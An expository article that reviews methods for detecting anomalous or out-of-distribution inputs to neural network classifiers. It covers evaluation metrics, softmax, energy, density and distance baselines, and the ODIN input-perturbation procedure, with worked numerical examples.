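# Subset scanning and input perturbation for detecting anomalous inputs to neural networks

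## What an anomalous input is and how detectors are judged

Anomalous-input detection means recognizing, while a trained neural network is in use, that an input differs from its training data. The network does not detect such inputs by itself, because it computes an answer for any input of the right size. Subset scanning and input perturbation are two ways to detect them. Subset scanning searches the numbers inside the network for the group that departs furthest from what normal inputs produce. Input perturbation changes the input slightly before the network processes it, so that the network's response separates normal inputs from anomalous ones more clearly. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, the best-known detector that uses input perturbation.

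In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) cite a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that the definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as marked. A detector therefore needs a score to measure deviation and a threshold above which an input counts as anomalous.

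### A small classifier

A hypothetical neural network sorts photographs of skin into three classes: mole, melanoma and benign keratosis (a harmless rough growth). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. These numbers pass through layers of small calculating units called nodes. The first layer has 100 nodes, the second has 50 and the last has 3.

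A node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks replaces a negative total with zero. If a node received only the numbers 0.5 and 1.0, with weights 2 and −0.6 and a constant of 0.1, it would produce 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. This result is the node's activation for this photograph. A different photograph gives a different activation at the same node, but the weights don't change after training. Training runs labeled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct class.

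The three nodes of the last layer produce the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax turns logits $z_1, z_2, z_3$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

Logits of 4 for mole, 2 for melanoma and 1 for keratosis have exponentials of 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest probability, 0.84, is the softmax score, which is also the simplest anomaly detector. Exponentials grow fast, so small changes in the logits matter. For example, raising the mole logit from 4 to 5 increases the softmax score to 0.94.

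The classifier has no output for "none of the three". A photograph of a bicycle is also 3,072 numbers, so it also gets three probabilities that sum to one, and one of them can be much higher than the others. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, the probability of its top digit averaged 91%.

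### Anomalous inputs and hard ones

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. A source is a probability distribution over possible inputs, so the label describes where a photograph came from, and two sources can in principle yield the same photograph. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, is stricter and counts a distribution as OOD only if nearly all of its mass lies where the training distribution has practically none. Under that definition, a bell curve centered on 2 is not OOD relative to one centered on 0, because the two overlap everywhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses exactly this pair as its toy example of OOD data. The looser definition is more common in practice, but it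 allows sources to overlap, and where they do, no detector can be right every time.

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. For example, an attacker might add a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a mole so that the network classifies it as melanoma, though a dermatologist would still see a mole. The detector ODIN also perturbs inputs using similar mathematics, but it raises the softmax score of whatever input it receives, whereas an attacker lowers the probability of the true class.

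A hard input is not necessarily anomalous. A photo of a mole that looks much like a melanoma, taken with the usual camera at the usual clinic, is in-distribution even if the classifier splits its probability evenly between classes or gets the answer wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and OOD detection as separate problems. Li and colleagues give a real example from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Many of its pictures contain objects from several classes, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is unsure about them even though they come from the collection it was trained on.

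A classifier can also be right about an OOD input. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape missing from its training data. The answer "ape" is still correct. They therefore distinguish an outlier label, which records whether the input came from a different distribution, from a failure label, which records whether the classifier got it wrong. They object that researchers usually justify detectors as a way to catch failures but test them against outlier labels. Under that test, a detector is scored as correct when it accepts an in-distribution image that the classifier misdiagnosed.

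This complaint seems fair, though Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the failure label. A method that alters the classifier also changes the set of failures, so two methods end up being tested on different sets. This problem doesn't arise for detectors that leave the classifier unchanged. Even so, Liang and colleagues, like most researchers on OOD detection, test against the outlier label. Their results directly show how well a detector spots foreign images, but are only indirect evidence of how well it catches wrong answers.

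### A new disease and a new camera

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs into those with semantic shift, which belong to a class absent from training, and those with non-semantic shift, which belong to a training class but take a new form.

A photograph of a vascular lesion, a disease outside the three classes, taken with the clinic's usual equipment is an example of semantic shift, and every answer available to the classifier is wrong. If the patient has an ordinary mole but the picture comes from a phone, the shift is non-semantic. The right answer is then available, though the classifier may not give it. A phone picture of a vascular lesion combines both shifts. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) combined scanning with perturbation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, and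 tested for both unknown diseases and unfamiliar ways of taking the picture.

Many papers use "covariate shift" to mean roughly the same thing as non-semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the probability of each label given the image unchanged, and semantic shift as a case where the training and test data have no classes in common. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also lists adversarial inputs under covariate shift. Usage varies, though. Jaeger and colleagues apply "non-semantic" to a picture of a house number shown to the ape-and-bear classifier, which is a semantic shift in the terms above because the picture belongs to a new class.

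Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images from the new camera. Zhang and colleagues count such images as in-distribution, because a blurry dog is still a dog and a flag would stop the classifier from giving an answer it could get right. Existing detectors do badly by that standard. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that they rely heavily on changes of form even when they are meant to find new classes, and so reject familiar classes in a new style. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in the medical benchmarks *OpenMIBOOD*, favor flagging images from a new scanner. Medical training data are often scarce, so it may not be possible to make a classifier robust to the new scanner, and recognizing the scanner is then useful in itself. For any one clinic, the answer depends largely on whether the classifier stays accurate on phone pictures. If it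 does, each flag wastes a doctor's time, but if accuracy drops sharply, the flags may be the only warning.

Benchmarks also sort OOD data into near-OOD, which resembles the training data closely, and far-OOD, which hardly resembles it at all. For the skin classifier, an unseen skin disease would be near and a street scene far. The exact rule varies from one benchmark to the next:

- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, let near-OOD differ by semantic shift only, while far-OOD adds an obvious change of style.
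- Zhang and colleagues sort by content when the training set is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Other collections of object pictures are near; digits, textures and scenery are far. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, they sort by how well existing detectors perform.
- *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses "near" for held-out classes of the same dataset and "far" for a different type of medical image.
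- Gutbrod and colleagues, whose brain-scan classifier separates healthy subjects from Alzheimer's patients, put scans with stroke lesions in the near group and scans of the heart or abdomen in the far group. CT scans of the same people also count as near, although the diagnoses are unchanged, because a classifier trained on MRI could hardly be expected to read them.

On ImageNet, near-OOD data are harder to detect partly by construction. Near-OOD results from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

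### What a detector takes in and gives back

Subset scanning and input perturbation usually work as post-hoc detectors, which can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it. Such a detector needs the trained network and usually some normal data. For the skin classifier, the normal data might be a few hundred clinic photographs whose activations show what to expect at each node. In the first *OpenOOD*, Yang and colleagues note that post-hoc detectors are easy to plug in and work with many network designs. The classifier's diagnoses can also stay the same, because it still processes the original photograph as usual.

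Some detectors also need anomalous examples for tuning. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose ODIN's settings, then tested it on the rest of that dataset. Zhang and colleagues criticize this practice because a clinic does not know in advance which anomalies will turn up. In their benchmark, they tune detectors on anomalous classes that do not appear in the test.

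The detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$ and flags the input if $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. The developer can set $\lambda$ from normal data alone, for example at the value below which 95% of normal scores fall. A single score does not identify the kind of anomaly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that each kind of anomaly, including adversarial images, scored clearly apart from normal images, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily.

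### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives these anomaly scores, higher meaning more anomalous, to ten invented photographs:

| Photographs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five normal | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Five anomalous | 0.15, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Five photographs of each kind make 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The anomalous photograph at 0.15 scores higher than one normal photograph, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The anomalous photograph therefore scores higher in 1 + 4 + 15 = 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report the AUROC as a percentage.

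The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of anomalous inputs flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Here the detector flags three anomalous photographs before any normal ones, so the curve first rises to 0.6. It stays at 0.6 while the normal share goes from 0 to 0.2, at 0.8 from 0.2 to 0.8, and at 1 from 0.8 to 1. The area is 0.12 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.80, the same as before.

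A working detector uses one threshold, and the false-positive rate at 95% measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of anomalous inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. With only five normal photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 0.70. Two of the five anomalous photographs (0.15 and 0.60) score below it, so the rate is 40%. The measure is sensitive to the few most unusual normal inputs. If the normal photograph at 0.70 had scored 0.50, the rate would halve to 20%, while the AUROC would rise only from 0.80 to 0.84.

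Neither number reflects how rare anomalies are. If a detector accepts 95% of normal photographs and 40% of anomalous ones, and it is given photographs of 1,000 patients, ten of whom have an unknown disease, it will flag six of the ten and about 50 of the other 990. Roughly one flag in nine is then correct.

AUROC can show which kinds of shift are harder to detect. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from half the classes of a large image collection. Their own detector reached an AUROC of 0.698 on photographs of the remaining classes (semantic shift), 0.845 on sketches of the trained classes (non-semantic shift) and 0.891 on sketches of the remaining classes (both). This order is bad for the skin clinic, because an unknown disease in a familiar-looking photograph is the hardest case to detect. Li and colleagues tested whether detectors can tell hard inputs from anomalous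 ones. Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating ImageNet's ambiguous multi-object photographs from OOD images.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that anomalous inputs tend to score lower than normal ones. Multiplying every score in the table by −1 turns the 20 wins into losses and leaves 5 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 0.20. In general, reversing a score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, so 0.20 is as informative as 0.80 if one knows to reverse the score. This can be hard to know in advance because the right direction can depend on the kind of anomaly. Zhang and colleagues applied the softmax score to a network that estimates age from faces and got an AUROC of 0.58 on pictures of textures but 0.40 on pictures of places. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for places to 0.60 but lower the one for textures to 0.42.

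Papers disagree about which class is "positive". Liang and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues and the first *OpenOOD* treat in-distribution inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues switched to treating OOD inputs as positive in *OpenOOD* version 1.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same as long as the sign of the score is switched too, but the false-positive rate at 95% becomes a different quantity. If anomalous inputs are positive, the threshold in the example has to be 0.15 to catch all five anomalous photographs. Four of the five normal photographs then raise a false alarm, so the false-positive rate is 80% instead of 40%. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive but set the threshold using the normal ones.

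From here on, a higher score means a more anomalous input. AUROC is the probability that an anomalous input scores higher than a normal one. The false-positive rate at 95% is the share of anomalous inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. Hsu and colleagues instead report the share of anomalous inputs rejected at the same threshold, so their 37.5% for sketches of the trained classes corresponds to a false-positive rate of 62.5%.

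## Softmax-confidence and density baselines

Researchers usually compare a new detector with two simpler kinds. A confidence detector flags an input when the classifier's confidence in its answer is low. A density detector fits a statistical model to normal data and flags an input that lies where normal inputs are rare. Both kinds miss some anomalous inputs that a person would notice immediately.

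### The softmax score

The softmax detector flags inputs with low softmax scores, using one minus the softmax score as the anomaly score. The mole photograph, with class probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, has an anomaly score of 0.16, and a photograph with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an anomaly score of 0.60. The method assumes that a classifier is less confident on anomalous inputs than on normal ones.

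Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this assumption with existing datasets. They trained a classifier on one dataset, used that dataset's test set as normal inputs, and took anomalous inputs from elsewhere. For images, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) or MNIST (handwritten digits). They also tried text classifiers, including one that labels each word of a newspaper article by part of speech.

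| Training data | Anomalous inputs | Mean softmax score of anomalous inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | random (Gaussian) noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MNIST | printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text | tweets | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

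The classifier's average confidence on noise was 91%, but the detector still ranked noise as more anomalous than a real digit 90% of the time, because real digits usually scored even higher. The softmax score is therefore useful for ranking inputs but misleading as a probability of being right. The detector did little better than guessing on weblogs, which resemble newspaper prose more than tweets do.

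Salehi and colleagues say that this work coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and that its baseline remains hard to beat. Li and colleagues also count the baseline among the most competitive methods of its kind, though they are otherwise very critical of such methods.

### Why classifiers are confident about strange inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel blame the exponentials in the softmax, which turn a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. Hsu and colleagues add an explanation from probability theory. A classifier learns only from in-distribution inputs, so its output is the probability of a class $y$ given the input $x$ and given that $x$ is in-distribution, which they write as $d_{in}$. By the rule for conditional probability,

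$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

Suppose the skin classifier is given the photograph of a bicycle, and the probability that the photograph comes from the clinic's usual source is only 0.1, while the probability that it comes from that source and shows a mole is 0.09. Both are low, as they should be. But the classifier's confidence in "mole" is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, because the division removes the information that the photograph probably doesn't come from that source.

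The argument shows only that a strange input can receive high confidence. If the 0.1 had split evenly among the three classes, each would have a confidence of 0.33 and the softmax detector would flag the bicycle. The split depends on which features the classifier has learned. Li and colleagues point out that training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match some of the dog's features, the network will classify the dog as a truck with high confidence.

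Networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on normal pictures, so detectors that rely on this confidence did no better than chance on them. Across 14 networks, detectors that use the logits had an average false-positive rate of more than 60% at a 95% true-positive rate.

Hsu and colleagues tried to make the network learn the two parts of the fraction separately. They replaced each logit with a quotient $h_i(x)/g(x)$, hoping that $h_i$ would behave like the numerator above and $g$ like the denominator. After training, the detector uses either the largest $h_i$ or $g$ as its score instead of the quotient. They acknowledge that this structure encourages the separation but doesn't guarantee it. The method isn't post-hoc, because it requires training a network with a new final layer. The divisor $g$ acts like the temperature in ODIN, except that it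 varies with the input.

### The energy score

The softmax score discards the overall size of the logits. The mole photograph had logits of 4, 2 and 1. A photograph with logits of 1, −1 and −2 has the same gaps between them, so it gets exactly the same softmax score of 0.84. The energy score keeps the difference. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ and temperature $T$ it is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i/T}$$

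With $T = 1$, the energy is −4.17 for the mole photograph and −1.17 for the other one. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the energy as a confidence measure based on all the logits. Higher energy indicates a more anomalous input, so the second photograph is more suspicious. The method relies on the assumption that anomalous inputs produce smaller logits overall.

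*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows that the logarithm of the softmax score equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the mole photograph, this sum is −4.17 + 4 = −0.17, the logarithm of 0.84. Adding the largest logit cancels much of what the energy measures. In the paper's example, a normal picture and a picture of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, and the energy score is among the logit-based detectors that did poorly in the tests by Li and colleagues.

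### Density models and the house numbers

A density detector scores inputs without using the classifier. The developer fits a model $p(x)$ to the normal inputs, which don't need labels. The anomaly score of a new input $x$ is $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the input's likelihood under the model. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trace the proposal to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

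For images, $p(x)$ usually comes from a neural network. A normalizing flow, for example, converts an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $u$ by steps that it can also run backward. Training makes the lists from normal images look like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p(u) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right|$$

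The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, whose pictures show animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They reported results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the 3,072 numbers in a picture, so lower values mean higher likelihood. Unseen CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, by an average of about 3,300 bits per picture.

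The same failure appeared with other datasets and other types of model. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN. PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and variational autoencoders failed in the same way. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and the gap was there throughout training. But a Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives lower likelihood to CIFAR-10, so reversing the score would fix the models that fail but break this one.

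### Explanations for the failure

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. This can give anomalous pictures higher likelihoods than normal ones. Suppose each picture is a single number, normal pictures follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalous pictures follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.25. A model that has learned the normal pictures' curve exactly has its highest density at 0, where the anomalous pictures cluster. Their average log-likelihood is therefore −1.044, against −1.419 for the normal pictures.

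For flows whose stretching term is the same for every input, an approximate formula always gives the higher likelihood to the dataset with the smaller pixel variance. SVHN has a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 in all three color channels, so the formula gives it the higher likelihood. Moving pixels toward middle gray, which shrinks the variance, also raised the likelihood as the formula predicts. The approximation is rough and does not cover the ordinary Glow, though that model behaved the same way.

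A related explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be very unlike anything drawn from it. If 3,072 numbers each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the densest point is a list of 3,072 zeros, yet almost every draw lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it. Likewise, the CIFAR-10 Glow gave its highest likelihood to pictures of a single flat color, at 0.589 bits per dimension. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures, all groups of ten such pictures, and about 1% of the normal groups.

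Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an exact identity, which they take from a 2022 paper by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let $P$ be the normal distribution of inputs, $Q$ the anomalous one and $P_\theta$ the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log P_\theta] = D(Q\|P_\theta) - D(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly the model fits a distribution. Detection by likelihood works on average if the result is positive. In the one-number example the model is perfect, so $D(P\|P_\theta)$ is 0. The other divergence is 0.318 and the entropy difference is −0.693, which gives −0.375, the same gap as before. The result is negative because the anomalous pictures are less varied than the normal ones, and the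 divergence is too small to offset this.

So even a perfect model can fail, but it is less clear whether that explains the house numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that attributes the failures to errors in the fitted models. The answer depends on whether the two distributions overlap. If CIFAR-10's source could practically never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density near zero, $D(Q\|P_\theta)$ would be very large, and likelihood would work. On that assumption, the failures come from errors in the trained models.

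### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) offer a more concrete diagnosis and a fix in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume that an input consists of a background part and a semantic part, such as the empty area around a shirt and the shirt itself, and that the background dominates the likelihood. For a PixelCNN-type model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Images of digits contain many black pixels, so the model gives them high likelihoods.

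Their repair uses two models. One learns the normal data as usual. The other, the background model, learns copies of the same data in which random changes have destroyed the semantic part. For each pixel, the procedure decides at random, usually with a probability of 10% to 20%, whether to replace the value with a different one. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

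where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. A low value means an anomalous input. Some invented log-likelihoods show the cancellation:

| Picture | Background, both models | Object, ordinary model | Object, background model | Ordinary total | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt (normal) | −1,000 | −500 | −900 | −1,500 | 400 |
| Digit (anomalous) | −300 | −800 | −810 | −1,100 | 10 |

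The digit has a higher ordinary total because its background is simple. Subtraction removes the background's contribution, leaving a measure of how much better the ordinary model predicts the object. This works only if both models capture the background about equally well.

The ratio raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues also built a harder, more realistic test by training a model on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and testing it on classes discovered after 2016. On this test, the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, and the ratio raised AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. This still beat the other detectors they tried, including the softmax score at 0.634.

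Ren and colleagues' method and ODIN both perturb inputs, but for different purposes. Ren and colleagues randomly change training data to build a second model, and they score the test input as it is. ODIN makes a calculated change to the test input without training another model. Both methods originally needed some anomalous examples for tuning. Ren and colleagues tuned the rate of random changes on anomalies not used in the final test, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, and showed that simulated anomalies can also be used.

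### Distances in feature space

A developer can also measure density on a network's activations instead of on pixels. The usual choice is the layer just before the logits, whose activations form the input's feature vector $f(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the feature vectors of each class form a bell-shaped cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape and orientation. From labeled training data they compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

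$$M(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in directions where normal inputs vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, and the nearest class mean is (0, 0). An input at (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, while one at (0, 2) scores 2²/1 = 4, although both are at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean.

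Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that clusters of this kind lead mathematically to a softmax classifier. But features with other shapes can also produce a softmax classifier, so having one doesn't show that the features form such clusters. Their better evidence is that assigning each picture to the class with the nearest mean, by this distance, was about as accurate as the network itself.

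Lee and colleagues tested the method with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house-number images as the anomalies. At a 95% true-positive rate, the softmax score had a false-positive rate of 67.5%, and the Mahalanobis score on the last features alone reduced it to 45.5%. Adding a small input perturbation, similar to ODIN's, reduced it to 7.7%. Combining scores from several layers without the perturbation gave 8.6%, and using both gave 3.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from these additions rather than the distance itself. Combining layers requires a weight for each one. According to Hsu and colleagues, the original method fitted these weights on a small set that included anomalous inputs, though Lee and colleagues report that the method still performs well when tuned on normal data alone.

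*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses distances to individual training inputs instead of bell-shaped clusters. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, measures the distance from the new input to every stored training input, and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest as the anomaly score. If the closest training inputs lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and $k$ is 2, the score is 0.3. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note that this method has to store and search a set of reference vectors, while the Mahalanobis method keeps only a compact summary of the training data.

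Distance in feature space fails when the network has not learned features that distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Irrelevant features also weaken detection. On networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the anomalous data, and the best directions for one kind of anomaly made detection of other kinds worse.

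The baselines make different assumptions and require developers to supply different things, but all of them need some normal inputs to set the threshold.

| Score | Main assumption | What it needs besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The classifier is less sure about anomalous inputs | Nothing |
| Energy | Anomalous inputs produce smaller logits overall | Nothing |
| Likelihood | Anomalous inputs lie where the density of normal data is low | Unlabeled normal data and a density model (no classifier) |
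| Likelihood ratio | Both models capture the background equally well | As for likelihood, plus a background model and real or simulated anomalies for tuning |
| Mahalanobis | Each class forms a bell-shaped cluster of the same shape | Labeled training data; in the original version, also anomalies for the layer weights |
| Nearest neighbor | Normal inputs lie close to training inputs in feature space | Stored features of the training data |

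### Likelihood-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Better generative models still have this failure. Bomatter and colleagues repeated the experiment with flow matching, a recent way of training flows, and compared several repairs by AUROC. One repair, the complexity correction, accounts for how well a picture compresses, since simple pictures tend to get high likelihoods. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

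| Trained on | Anomalous inputs | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

Typicality and the complexity correction, the two older fixes, help with the well-known case but give mixed results elsewhere. For example, when a model is trained on faces and tested on house numbers, typicality does better than plain likelihood and the complexity correction does even worse. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) had already reported that the complexity correction reached an AUROC of only 0.518 with a Glow model trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, where plain likelihood works well.

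The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which ignores the likelihood. The method converts a picture into a list of 3,072 numbers and checks whether they look like independent draws from a bell curve, as they should for a normal picture. Its result on faces, 0.671, is still poor. It also wrongly flags some normal pictures with large areas of constant color.

Kim and Yoon still score pictures by likelihood, but they first add random noise to each test picture, with more noise for pictures whose features are less similar to stored features of normal pictures. Noise lowers the likelihood, so unfamiliar pictures score lower. The method worked about as well when they gave the flow model only the noise, without the picture. This suggests that the comparison with stored features is what detects unfamiliar pictures, and that the likelihood mostly measures the amount of noise.

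Li and colleagues argue that density detection is flawed in principle. The best possible score is the ratio of an input's density under the anomalous distribution to its density under the normal one, and $p(x)$ gives only the normal density. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves with variance 1, centered on 0 (normal) and 2 (anomalous). The true model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly normal, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centered far to the left gives larger numbers lower density across the range of the data, which happens to be the ideal ranking, and its AUROC is 0.92. Similarly, as they made a density model of ImageNet features fit worse, it detected anomalies better.

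*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) identifies a case where this objection doesn't apply. If anomalous inputs are spread evenly over the space, their density is constant, and ranking inputs by $p(x)$ alone is optimal. Whether they are spread evenly depends on the space, because changing coordinates changes densities. Järve and colleagues suspected that pixels were the wrong space, so they trained a diffusion model on a classifier's features instead.

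On CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.873 for near-OOD and 0.917 for far-OOD data, close to the leading detectors and well above a single bell curve fitted to the same features. With 200 ImageNet classes, it reached only 0.522 and 0.638, while the single bell curve reached 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. The result is also consistent with Li and colleagues' view that a better density model isn't necessarily a better detector, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

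Density-based detection remains an active subject, but recent work rarely relies on raw pixel likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes even the repaired methods for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers. Its method works on batches of inputs and keeps a separate likelihood for each node of the model.

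## Perturbing the input and reading the response

The softmax and density detectors score an input without changing it. ODIN also uses the softmax score, but it first raises the temperature and slightly changes the input. Liang and colleagues found that changing the input this way raises the scores of normal pictures more than those of most of the anomalous pictures, which moves the two groups' scores further apart.

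### How ODIN works

ODIN needs a trained classifier, a temperature $T$, a step size $\varepsilon$ and a threshold $\delta$. For an input $x$ and a classifier with logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$, it works in four steps:

1. The classifier processes $x$. Its largest logit gives the predicted class $\hat y$, and the detector computes that class's probability at temperature $T$, which is $S(x;T) = e^{f_{\hat y}(x)/T} / \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$.
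2. The detector computes the gradient of $\log S(x;T)$ with respect to the input. For the skin classifier this is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each number in the photograph. Each shows how fast $\log S$ rises as that number increases.
3. The detector moves every number in the photograph by $\varepsilon$, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. The result is $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x;T))$.
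4. The classifier processes $\tilde x$. If $S(\tilde x;T)$ is above $\delta$, the detector accepts the photograph as normal, and otherwise it flags it.

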